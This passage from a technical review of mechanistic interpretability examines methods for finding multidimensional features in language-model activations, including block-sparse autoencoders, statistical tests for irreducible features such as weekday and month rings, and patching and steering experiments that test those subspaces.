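where γ is a single learned number shared by all blocks. Apart from γ, this is the projection of the activation onto the block's subspace, and the method keeps the k blocks with the longest projections. The columns drift away from right angles during training, so Fel and colleagues correct them every 20 steps. The constraint prevents a block from using two of its vectors for the same direction. On the other hand, a projection also picks up part of any other active feature whose subspace overlaps, and without separate encoder weights the method can't learn to compensate.

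The group-lasso version replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a threshold. It computes coordinates with a free encoder, as the vanilla version does, and then shrinks each block's coordinate vector u to

max(1 − θ/‖u‖, 0)·u

Here θ is a learned threshold for that block. With θ = 0.2, the coordinates (0.8, 0.6) become (0.64, 0.48), which keeps their direction and reduces their length from 1 to 0.8. A block shorter than 0.2 becomes zero. The training objective adds a penalty on the sum of the block lengths, ‖f₁‖ + ‖f₂‖ + …, which Fel and colleagues apply only when more blocks are active than they want. Unlike the L1 penalty on separate coordinates, this penalty does not reward adding a diagonal atom within a block.

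It doesn't prevent duplicates across blocks, though. If two blocks span the weekday plane and each handles half of the circle, one block is active on each input and the length penalty is the same as with a single block for the whole circle. The only drawback is that the second block can't be used for another feature.

### SASA and the cost of a second block

Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that does charge for duplicates. Their method, SASA (for Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders), computes coordinates E_g·x for each group of latents, keeps the s groups with the longest coordinate vectors, and multiplies these by a decoder matrix D_g. This "top-s" selection works like that of the vanilla featurizer. The training objective is the mean squared error plus

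λ(‖D₁E₁‖∗ + ‖D₂E₂‖∗ + …)

The matrix D_gE_g maps an activation to the group's contribution to the reconstruction. Its *nuclear norm*, written ‖·‖∗, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how much the matrix scales its input along different directions.

This adapts the number of dimensions a group uses, as a short calculation shows. Suppose one group handles all the data, and the data have a mean square of m along some direction, uncorrelated with the other directions. If the group passes on a fraction w of the component along that direction, the loss is m(1 − w)² + λw. The loss is smallest at w = 1 − λ/(2m), or at w = 0 if m is below λ/2, so directions with too little variation drop out. For a unit circle, m is 1/2 along both axes of the plane. With λ = 0.1, a group of six latents would pass on 90 percent of the component along each axis and nothing along any other direction.

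Dalili and Mahdavi prove that under ideal conditions the best solution represents a multidimensional feature with a single group of latents. They assume that every activation contains only that feature, with values spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, where d is at least 2. They also assume that each group has at least d latents, that only one group may be active, and that λ is below t²/d. Every solution that minimizes the objective then sends almost all inputs to one group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace.

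This is because even part of a sphere varies along all d directions, so a second group adds the penalty for all of them again. For the unit circle with λ = 0.1, a single group gives a total loss of 0.19. Using one group for the points closer to the horizontal axis and another for those closer to the vertical axis would give at least 0.33.

Real activations contain many features at once. Extending the theorem to them depends on whether the encoder selects the right groups despite interference, a question Dalili and Mahdavi leave open. The theorem also describes the best solution, which training may not reach.

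### Regions, experts and partitions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, also treat the subspace as the unit, but they do not assume that an activation is a sum of features. They use a *mixture of factor analyzers*, which divides the activation space into overlapping regions. To generate an activation, the model picks one region k and computes

x = μ_k + W_k·z + noise

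where μ_k is the region's center, z is a short list of Gaussian coordinates and the columns of W_k span a local subspace. Rotating those columns leaves the distribution unchanged, so only the subspace is meaningful, as with the other block methods. Shafran and colleagues place the initial centers by clustering and then adjust all the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Their models have between 1,000 and 32,000 regions with ten local dimensions each.

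For a given activation, the model calculates the probability that each region produced it, then reconstructs the activation as an average over the regions, weighted by these probabilities. This works badly when several features are present. Suppose one region is centered at (1, 0), for a weekday, and another at (0, 1), for a city. A text with both has an activation of (1, 1), but every weighted average of the two centers lies on the line between them, with (0.5, 0.5) halfway. The model could use a separate region for each combination, but seven weekdays and fifty cities would need 350 regions. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for dictionaries made of points. Points that cover the combinations well cannot also lie close to the separate manifolds, provided the other feature's contribution is never close to zero.

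SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026, is closer to a block-sparse featurizer. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the encoder shrinks negative values toward zero and divides all its values among many *experts*, small subnetworks that each compress their share to a few coordinates. The method keeps the experts with the longest coordinate vectors across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active experts than others. A decoder then adds up the kept experts' contributions.

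*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* uses *neighbor distance minimization*, which rotates the activation space and divides the new axes into groups, so that every dimension belongs to exactly one subspace. For each activation, the method finds the nearest other activation within each subspace, then adjusts the rotation to minimize the average of these distances. It does not use regions or sparsity.

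A simple example shows why this might work. Three features have directions in a horizontal plane, and only one of them can be present at a time. Two more features lie along the vertical axis. Projected onto the horizontal plane, all the activations lie on three rays, so most have close neighbors. If the method instead grouped one horizontal axis with the vertical one, the activations would spread out over that plane and the distances between neighbors would grow. Short distances loosely correspond to low entropy, so the method, like ISA, looks for subspaces that are as independent as possible.

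The method starts with small subspaces of equal size. During training it estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much one reveals about another, and merges any pair whose mutual information is too high relative to their dimensions. The subspaces can therefore end up different sizes, but the result depends on the merging threshold. The subspaces are all perpendicular, so a layer with 768 dimensions has room for at most 384 planes. Superposition can occur only among features that share a subspace.

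### A benchmark with known manifolds

Fel and colleagues compared their three featurizers with a TopK SAE, SMixAE and the mixture of factor analyzers on artificial data with 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half the factors were line segments, which need one direction each. The rest were the seven other kinds of shape from the benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues, such as circles and spheres, which need two or three. Together the subspaces have about 237 dimensions, so these data, unlike the earlier data, involve real superposition.

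As in the earlier benchmark, every activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen factors, but this time with no added noise. Each method was trained on 300,000 activations, and the reported result is its best over a range of settings. One setting for the vanilla featurizer was 256 blocks of four dimensions, with four active.

For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence in 100,000 new activations. They reconstructed the factor's contribution from this block alone, using only inputs where the factor was present. The score is R², the share of the contribution's variance that the block reproduces, averaged over factors. The SAE could use as many of its best-fitting atoms as the factor had dimensions, and its coefficients could be negative, so it didn't need pairs of opposite atoms. As an upper limit, they calculated an "oracle"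 score with a least-squares fit that used the true subspaces of the four active factors.

| Method | R² | R² after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | – |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The repaired versions help explain the low scores. For SMixAE, Fel and colleagues removed the function that weakens negative values and selected the top blocks separately for each input. For the mixture, they kept its learned subspaces but chose several per activation and fitted their contributions jointly, in some cases with a little more training. The large improvement suggests that the mixture had found useful subspaces and failed mainly because it averaged them instead of adding them. It could not give every combination of factors its own region, because there are about 10.7 million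 ways to choose four factors from 128. Fel and colleagues describe the mixture's repair as a heuristic because it abandons the assumption that each activation comes from one region.

These results show that the block methods can solve the problem they were designed for with a single encoder pass, despite superposition. Fel and colleagues generated the data from the same sum of low-dimensional manifolds that motivates their methods, so the results can't show that real activations have this structure. A benchmark with one region per activation would presumably have favored the mixture. Every input also had the same number of factors, and no factor needed more than three dimensions.

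The SAE's average of 0.53 is hard to interpret because half of the factors were line segments, which fit its assumptions. Perfect scores on those would leave an average of only 0.06 on the curved factors, and any higher average on the curves would mean that it recovered some of the lines imperfectly. The block methods scored high, but *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* found that features still split across blocks in uncorrelated artificial data, so their success may depend on the settings.

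Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would fit language or video poorly if applied directly. In their less technical account, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also expect other kinds of data to need other variants.

### When the true features are correlated directions

A subspace method should also be tested on features that are single directions. The test is harder when these features tend to occur together, because the method may then wrongly group several directions into one subspace.

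Suppose "French" and "Paris" are one-dimensional features with perpendicular directions. Each is present in 1 percent of texts, and both are present in 0.5 percent. If each feature has its own block, an average of 0.02 blocks are active per text. If they share a two-dimensional block, the average falls to 0.015, and the block can still reconstruct either feature or both. A penalty on active blocks therefore favors merging them. The reduction equals the share of texts that contain both features. Selecting the top k blocks has a similar effect, since merging two features leaves room for another active block. Once the features share a block, their original directions score no better on the objective than any other axes in the plane.

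Fel and colleagues did not test this in their benchmark, because they chose the active factors uniformly at random. Such merging would also barely lower the benchmark's score, because when one factor is present, any particular other factor is present in only 3 of 127 cases. A block that held two perpendicular line segments and reconstructed both perfectly would score about 0.98 on each, and a block that held four would still score 0.93.

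SASA's nuclear-norm penalty doesn't solve the problem either. When features are perpendicular, their singular values add up, so the penalty is the same whether two features share a group or are in separate groups. In an experiment with known subspaces, Dalili and Mahdavi measured each group's effective rank, roughly the number of directions it uses. The penalty lowered this from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features, while it remained at 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. The penalty therefore responded to the true dimension, but groups for one-dimensional features still used about four times as many directions as they needed. The experiment did not isolate the effect of correlations, so something else may have caused the extra directions.

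Neighbor distance minimization merges dependent features by design. In one test, a small network stored 40 one-dimensional features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature from each group could be present at a time. The network placed the groups in perpendicular subspaces, which the method recovered almost perfectly as two six-dimensional subspaces. ISA would also treat each group as one block. Someone who wanted the 40 separate features would still have to find their directions within the subspaces.

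A mixture of factor analyzers can absorb the correlation between two features into a region's center or local subspace, without separating the features. The Ising model keeps the SAE's individual atoms, but its couplings are ambiguous. A positive coupling can come from two separate features that often occur together or from the two axes of a captured plane. Seven dog breeds that exclude one another have negative couplings, as do seven atoms that shatter a circle. The atoms' directions can help distinguish these last two cases, because the circle's seven atoms lie in a plane, while the breeds may each have their own axis.

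Researchers can often also tell that a block merges two features by plotting its coordinates. Texts with only the "French" feature lie along one line and texts with only the "Paris" feature lie along another, whereas weekdays form a ring. The number of dimensions alone doesn't distinguish these blocks, because both are two-dimensional.

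## Statistical tests for multidimensional features in language models

Engels and colleagues turned their definition of an irreducible feature into a test that can be run on activations without knowing the true subspaces. They used it to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension.

### When a feature is reducible

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

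- The feature is *separable*: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a *mixture*: on some fraction of the inputs b is exactly zero, so that this part of the data has fewer dimensions, and the rest of the data does not overlap with it.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of a place, while dog breeds with separate axes form a mixture. Real activations never meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes. The *separability index* is

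S(f) = the minimum of I(a; b) over all rotations

where I is the mutual information, which is zero for independent variables. For a two-dimensional feature, they center the points, divide them by one overall scale factor, sort them into a grid of 40 × 40 cells and calculate the mutual information at each of 1,000 angles. A low value means that some rotation nearly separates the coordinates.

The *mixture index* is

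M(f) = the maximum over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²])

In a plane, this means moving a narrow band around until it contains as many points as possible. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of its center line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. A high fraction of points in the band suggests that much of the data lies on a line. For points spread evenly around a circle, the fullest band runs along one edge of the circle and contains about 22 percent of them.

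### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The search starts from a trained SAE. For layer 7 of GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 atoms into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. For each cluster, they set all latents outside the cluster to zero and reconstructed the activations on which at least one latent in the cluster was active. They then projected these reconstructions onto the four planes spanned by consecutive pairs of the first five principal components, and averaged each index over the planes. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the clustering recovered both circles almost exactly.

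*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports three rings, found by inspecting about 500 clusters of GPT-2 features by eye: the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, and the ring's radius grew with that strength, so the whole shape resembles a cone.

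When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by S·(1 − M), weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Three randomly chosen clusters would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, so these ranks are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had picked these clusters because they looked like rings, and the result may only mean that shapes people notice tend to score well. The ranking also depends on how the two indices are combined. When the researchers sorted the clusters separately by each index and used the lower of the two positions, weekdays and years came 8th and 12th, but months fell to 105th.

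For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 atoms to its two most similar neighbors and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these and found weekdays and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible and interesting. In the Mistral rings, "weekend" also lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

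Engels and colleagues wrote that they did not know why they found so few interpretable cases. They may have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters (eight ranked above the weekday cluster), or their clustering may be too weak. Most multidimensional features may also need more than two dimensions, or such features may simply be rare. The search can't distinguish these possibilities, so it is poor evidence about how common multidimensional features are.

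### A square pushed sideways

The definition allows only rotations and shifts, whereas independent subspace analysis (ISA) allows any invertible linear map. This can change the verdict. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let a feature have the coordinates

(u₁ + u₂, u₂)

The feature's values fill a parallelogram, like a square whose top has been pushed sideways. ISA can undo the push by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, and it finds two one-dimensional sources. No rotation can do this, because two independent coordinates that each fill an interval must fill a rectangle, and rotating a parallelogram with slanted sides can't make it a rectangle. The feature isn't a mixture either, since its values cover the area evenly. It is therefore irreducible under the language-model definition, even though it is a sum of two independent one-dimensional features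 whose directions are 45 degrees apart.

Whitening the data first would remove the disagreement by turning the parallelogram back into a square. The procedure Engels and colleagues describe instead divides the data by a single number, which leaves the shape unchanged. Taken literally, their definition would classify almost any two features in superposition as irreducible if they are active together, because the features' directions are never exactly perpendicular.

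The index is less strict than the definition. For this parallelogram, the mutual information is lowest, at 0.36 bits, when one axis runs along the slanted sides, and no other shear of the square gives a higher minimum. In tests on artificial features, Engels and colleagues described values below 0.5 bits as a sign that a feature is probably separable. Pairs of directions that are close to perpendicular score far lower, so the lack of whitening probably did not produce the high-ranking clusters.

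Sample size may be a bigger problem. Counting points in a fine grid overestimates mutual information when there are few points. Two independent uniform coordinates would score roughly 0.4 bits from 1,000 points, and less than 0.05 bits from 10,000. Unless every cluster contributes the same number of points, the scores of rarely active clusters will be inflated more. Shuffling one coordinate relative to the other within each cluster would show the size of this bias. Engels and colleagues compared their clusters with one another and with artificial features, but did not report a shuffled baseline.

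### Why seven weekdays are never separable

If two independent coordinates take m and n different values, all m × n combinations occur and form a grid. Seven is prime, so seven points can form a grid only as a single row. Seven weekdays that lie in a plane but not on one line therefore can't be separable. This holds for ISA too, because an invertible linear map can't put them on a line. Differences in strength turn the points into rays from a common center, and rays in several directions can't form a product distribution either.

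The index does depend on the arrangement, but it doesn't favor a circle. For seven equally frequent points, with no noise and a grid fine enough to tell them apart, the values are:

| Arrangement of the seven days | Separability index |
|---|---|
| Two rows of four, with one corner missing | 0.13 bits |
| Regular heptagon | 1.95 bits |
| Irregular scatter (no two connecting lines parallel or perpendicular) | 2.52 bits |

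The heptagon scores lower than the irregular scatter because rotating it can line up three pairs of its corners at once. A high score for weekdays therefore rules out a grid but is not evidence for a ring. Months and years could fail the test more easily. Twelve months could form a three-by-four grid, and a hundred years could form a ten-by-ten grid, with the decade on one axis and the final digit on the other.

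The test then depends more on the mixture index, which doesn't favor a ring either. A line through any two of the seven points contains two sevenths of the data, so every arrangement scores at least about 29 percent. A regular heptagon gets this minimum score, as does any arrangement in which no three points nearly line up. Taken literally, the mixture condition would even make seven exact points reducible, because two of them lie on a line and the others lie off it.

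Weekday features may include values between the seven days. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". At layer 30, the first fell on the side of Tuesday nearer Monday, and the second on the side nearer Wednesday. Intermediate values like these lower the mixture index and make a continuous feature more plausible. But the researchers wrote these phrases specifically to produce intermediate values. In the clusters their search found, the points gathered at the days themselves, except for "weekend" in Mistral 7B.

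### What a plane can hide

Both indices are calculated in planes, and a plane can make separate directions look like a circle. Suppose that each weekday has a direction of its own, with all seven perpendicular, and that all days also share a "day of the week" direction. In the full space this is a clear mixture: along Monday's own axis, the other six days all sit at zero, so a single narrow band contains 86 percent of the data. Now project the seven perpendicular directions onto the plane in which day k has coordinates proportional to

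cos(360°·k/7) and sin(360°·k/7)

Any space with seven perpendicular directions contains this plane, in which the days form a regular heptagon in calendar order. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, would pick out this plane even if neighboring days were only slightly more similar than other pairs. If each day has its own direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.05 between neighboring days and zero between all other pairs, the plane contains about 36 percent of the variance among the days, compared with all of it if the days lay on a circle.

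The clustering step wouldn't exclude this case. If the shared direction is as strong as the separate ones, any two days have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, which is enough to link them in the Mistral search. Varying strength would then make the shared direction the first principal component and put the heptagon in the second and third, as in the rings that Engels and colleagues found.

The calendar order still shows that the network represents nearby months as similar. Not counting rotations and reflections, there are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a ring and almost 20 million ways to arrange twelve months, so the month ring is not an accident. Testing whether the months' representations lie in a plane requires measuring how much they vary outside it.

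Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, normalized the same SAE reconstructions for the Mistral weekdays and months to length one and plotted three principal components instead of two. The weekdays and months each still formed a closed loop, but not a flat circle, because both loops bent substantially along the third component, which the original plots had left out.

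### Why months form a circle

A circle can arise from the statistics of text without any calendar arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain this with word embedding models such as word2vec, which assign one vector to each word and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j occur together. The inner products between the learned vectors approximate

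Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict.

Now suppose that Mᵢⱼ for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. Each row of the table M is then the row above it moved along by one place. The principal components of such a table are always waves, and month m has the coordinates

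r₁cos(30°·m), r₁sin(30°·m), r₂cos(60°·m), r₂sin(60°·m), …

The first pair of components goes around once a year, the second pair twice, and so on. How quickly co-occurrence falls with distance determines each pair's radius. If it falls smoothly, the first pair has the largest radius, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle. By the same argument, sequences with two ends, such as historical years, form open curves.

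Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the prediction for months on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The assumption that only distance matters explained 87 percent of the variation in the month table. After they aligned each predicted plane with the data, predicted and actual month vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 over the first four components, compared with 0.35 when the month names were shuffled. The cluster rankings lack this kind of baseline, although it tests the order of the months and not whether a plane is the right unit.

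The circle of months doesn't require the months to occur together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all month–month entries from the co-occurrence table and still recovered the months in the correct order around a circle, because words like "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons. Large language models showed similar geometry. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports calendar circles in simpler settings, both in small autoencoders trained on word counts and in the principal components of the counts themselves.

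The theory supports subspaces over directions in one respect. The two waves in each pair have the same amplitude, so the axes within each plane are arbitrary. The theory also implies that a single plane is too small. Karkada and colleagues found that month co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance. If so, the first circle can contain at most about 63 percent of the variance among the twelve months, and at that limit the second circle contains another 17 percent. Both circles depend on the same month, so they aren't independent, and ISA would put them in the same block.

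Modell and colleagues suggest that a network might benefit from the extra dimensions because they let a linear readout compute more functions of the date. From a flat circle, a linear readout can compute only a single wave per year, such as one that is high in summer and low in winter. With a second circle, it can also separate summer and winter from spring and autumn.

Storan and colleagues found something similar for stars and other celestial objects. Earlier researchers had reported that language models place these objects on a sphere, according to their positions in the sky. In five of the seven models, the activations contained the sphere's three dimensions and, as the theory predicts, further blocks of five and seven dimensions, which a plot of three components does not show.

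### Curves from random walks

PCA also turns data with no meaningful shape into smooth curves. In a random walk through a space with thousands of dimensions, every step goes in a new random direction. The first principal component traces half a wave over time and the second a full wave, so a plot of the two shows a smooth arch. Together they contain about 76 percent of the variance. If the walk has twelve steps and returns to its starting point, the plot shows a ring that contains about 63 percent of the variance, the same as the limit for months.

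*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns about this effect in plots of how networks change during training. Turning points in these plots need support from independent measurements because random motion also produces them. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) makes a more general point about PCA in neuroscience, where researchers use it in much the same way. PCA optimizes a particular statistical quantity, and the simple pattern it returns can mislead.

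In a PCA plot of a random walk, nearby points really are more similar than distant ones, but the plot wrongly makes the data appear to follow a simple curve in a few dimensions. A ring of months or an arch of years is therefore good evidence that similarity falls as the months or years get further apart. To support a low-dimensional feature, the plane should also contain clearly more variance than it would for a random walk.

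This applies to the many curves researchers have found since. Bhalla and colleagues wrote template sentences in which only one quantity changed, such as an age, a temperature or a color, and applied PCA to the activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. All of these produced curved arrangements in which similar values lay close together. The colors formed a bowl, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. These examples suggest that Engels and colleagues' search missed many candidates. But Bhalla and colleagues chose quantities that vary smoothly, and a smooth response to them would be enough to produce curves. They describe their use of "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

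### Tests beyond the plot

Another test compares distances along a curve with distances between the values it represents. Modell and colleagues applied it to GPT-2's representations of years. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances did not match because recent years were farther apart than early ones. When the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year GPT-2 was released, the distances matched much better, with a correlation of 0.99. They chose this scale after seeing the mismatch, so new data would have to confirm it. The method can also go wrong when noise creates a shortcut between distant parts of a curve, and they often had to remove such shortcuts by hand.

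Modell's *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) instead tests predictions on held-out examples. Its *Manifold Probe* looks for functions of a known quantity that a linear readout can predict from the activations. It finds the most predictable function first, then the most predictable one uncorrelated with it, and so on. It then uses these functions to reconstruct the curve or surface and the subspace that contains it. Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. He fitted it on half of each set and tested it on the other half. A function scores zero or less on the test half if the readout predicts it no better than the function's average would.

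Several functions of the release date passed this test, and some were easier to predict than the date itself. The functions are defined only up to rotation. When Modell rotated the top five so that each was close to zero for most dates, they roughly separated the decades. The top 32 functions of location picked out many individual states. So the same subspace can be described as one curve or as several directions for particular decades, and accurate prediction isn't evidence for one description over the other. The probe also needs labeled examples, so it can't find features that nobody has thought of.

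*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method meant to separate curved features from linear ones without labels. The small changes that an activation can undergo as the input varies span its *tangent space*. If a feature is a direction that can vary in strength, its contribution to the activation points along one of these changes, since strengthening the feature only makes the contribution longer. If a feature is a circle centered at zero, the changes run along the circle, at right angles to the feature's contribution, which points out from the center. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear features and remove the circular ones.

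Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network that had to add numbers modulo 53 and also reproduce a short list of separate values. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the list but reduced addition to chance accuracy, while keeping only the remainder did the opposite. In three language models, most of the content they could translate into words was in the tangent part. Arithmetic was an exception in two of them. In OLMo-2 7B, the remainder alone worked better than the whole activation, and in Llama 3.2 3B, removing either part hurt performance.

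For weekdays, however, this method tests for a different property than the indices of Engels and colleagues do. The GPT-2 weekdays lie on a cone because their strength varies. Scaling a point on a cone moves it along a ray that stays on the cone, so the point lies in its own tangent space, just as a point on a single direction does. If the estimated tangent space includes these changes in strength, the method classifies the weekday cone as linear, even though the feature has more than one dimension.

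## Experiments that alter subspaces in language models

Statistical tests can find structure in how activations vary, but they can't show whether later layers use it. For example, GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a ring. But when Engels and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it got only 8 right, about as many as it would by guessing.

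To find out what a network uses, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. In *activation patching*, they run a model on two prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Friday is". They then repeat the Monday run, replacing the activation of the token "Monday" at one layer with that of "Friday" from the other run. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the activation carried the information about the day. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation inside a chosen subspace, which tests whether that part is enough to change the answer.

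### Replacing the circle of weekdays

Engels and colleagues made the 49 weekday prompts by combining seven starting days with durations of one to seven days, and they made 144 month prompts the same way from the twelve months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 weekday prompts and 143 month prompts, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts. Neither model could solve the same problems written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

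They then looked for a circle in the activations of the token that names the starting day or month. They reduced these activations to their first five principal components, then fitted a linear map, the *circular probe*, from those components to two coordinates, so that the days or months landed as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle. To turn Monday into Friday, they set the two coordinates to Friday's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. They did not copy an activation from a Friday prompt. The two coordinates were therefore the model's only information about the day, apart from what it could still get from other tokens or earlier layers.

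In early layers, patching the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. The circle patch also usually outperformed a patch of all five principal components, but the comparison was uneven because the circle patch erased the rest of the activation, while the five-component patch left it in place, including any other trace of the original day. Engels and colleagues did not include a one-dimensional baseline.

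They also tested the weekday plane that they had found by clustering SAE atoms at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They measured the *logit* of the original answer minus that of the target answer, where a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. The more negative the difference, the more likely the target is relative to the original answer. At layer 8, a circle fitted inside the SAE plane gave an average of −2.01, and an ordinary circular probe trained at that layer gave −2.58, or odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favor of the target. When they used the same two probes at layer 6, the ordinary one stopped working (0.029), while the one in the SAE plane still gave −2.32. The SAE plane therefore seems less tied to the details of one layer, although fitting the circle inside it still required labeled days.

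Finally, they wrote points from across the plane into layer 5 of Mistral 7B, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The model's preferred answer depended mainly on the angle, and they concluded that the angle encodes the day. However, seven separate detectors, each with its own direction in the plane, would produce much the same results. If the model chose the day whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation, it would choose the day with the nearest direction at any distance from the center.

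### Steering along a curve

Patching swaps one value for another, whereas *steering* moves an activation gradually. To steer Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues sorted the activations for a concept into five to ten bins along its scale and moved in small straight steps from the center of one bin to the center of the next. For temperature, they had the model complete a sentence about the weather and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning", which changed smoothly and predictably along the path. They did not compare this with steering along a single direction, which might have worked nearly as well for temperature and age, since they describe both as lines.

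Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through these averages. They then moved from one answer to another in 50 steps along each path. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbors. Sometimes tokens unrelated to the task became more likely than any single answer. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, shows a straight path on which the model predicts tokens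 that aren't days.

Moving in a straight line from one day to another fails because the seven days form a heptagon. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart on the circle, so the midpoint between them lies at only 22 percent of the circle's radius, close to the average of all seven days. Moving along a single direction therefore cannot take the model through the days of the week in order.

This result isn't evidence for a plane over seven directions, though. The curve is built to pass through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should predict those days when the activation reaches them. The method also doesn't force the curve into a plane, since seven averages can span up to six dimensions. If each day had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, moving along a curve through the seven averages would weaken one day's direction while strengthening the next,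 and the answers would still change in order.

### Seven spokes

Moving an activation around a ring is a meaningful way to change the day only if the points between two days also represent something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they moved the weekday token's layer 2 activation around a fitted ring at constant speed. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. When they did the same at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened, the output changed more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues expect early layers to represent the day and late layers to represent the prediction, so they consider the layer 2 result more informative about the concept of a weekday.

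They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2, in any direction, affects layer 28. Earlier work had found that networks tend to be insensitive to small changes around naturally occurring activations. Across the plane, sensitivity was lowest along seven spokes, one through each day, which extended beyond the ring. The pattern also appeared with the arithmetic prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues used. It weakened but did not disappear when the researchers removed the weekday tokens from the output, so the model's preference for naming one of seven days can't fully explain it.

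Points between the spokes for neighboring days might represent times of day. In plots by Engels and colleagues, early and late times shifted a day's representation toward those of its neighbors. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size, and 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

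They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway to its neighbor along the ring hardly changed the predicted hour. A change of the same size along the part of the late-minus-early difference outside the ring's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Because the two changes were the same size, this is stronger evidence than the earlier plots. The hour affects the output through activations outside the plane, and the space between two weekdays doesn't encode it.

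Gupta and colleagues also found that in ordinary web text, weekday activations form seven clusters with few activations between them. This favors a dictionary with one atom per day, although seven unrelated atoms would not represent the order of the days.

### Number helices

Numbers are a better test of continuous structure because there are many more values. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums a + b, with both numbers between 0 and 99, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models solved 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of them. The activations for a number rose steadily along one direction and also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and modeled the activation for a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

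a, cos(360°·a/T) and sin(360°·a/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this a generalized helix, since a circle combined with a line makes a helix. It contains both multidimensional subspaces and single directions. The period of 10 needs a plane, but the period of 2 adds only one direction, which separates even from odd numbers, because its sine is zero for all whole numbers.

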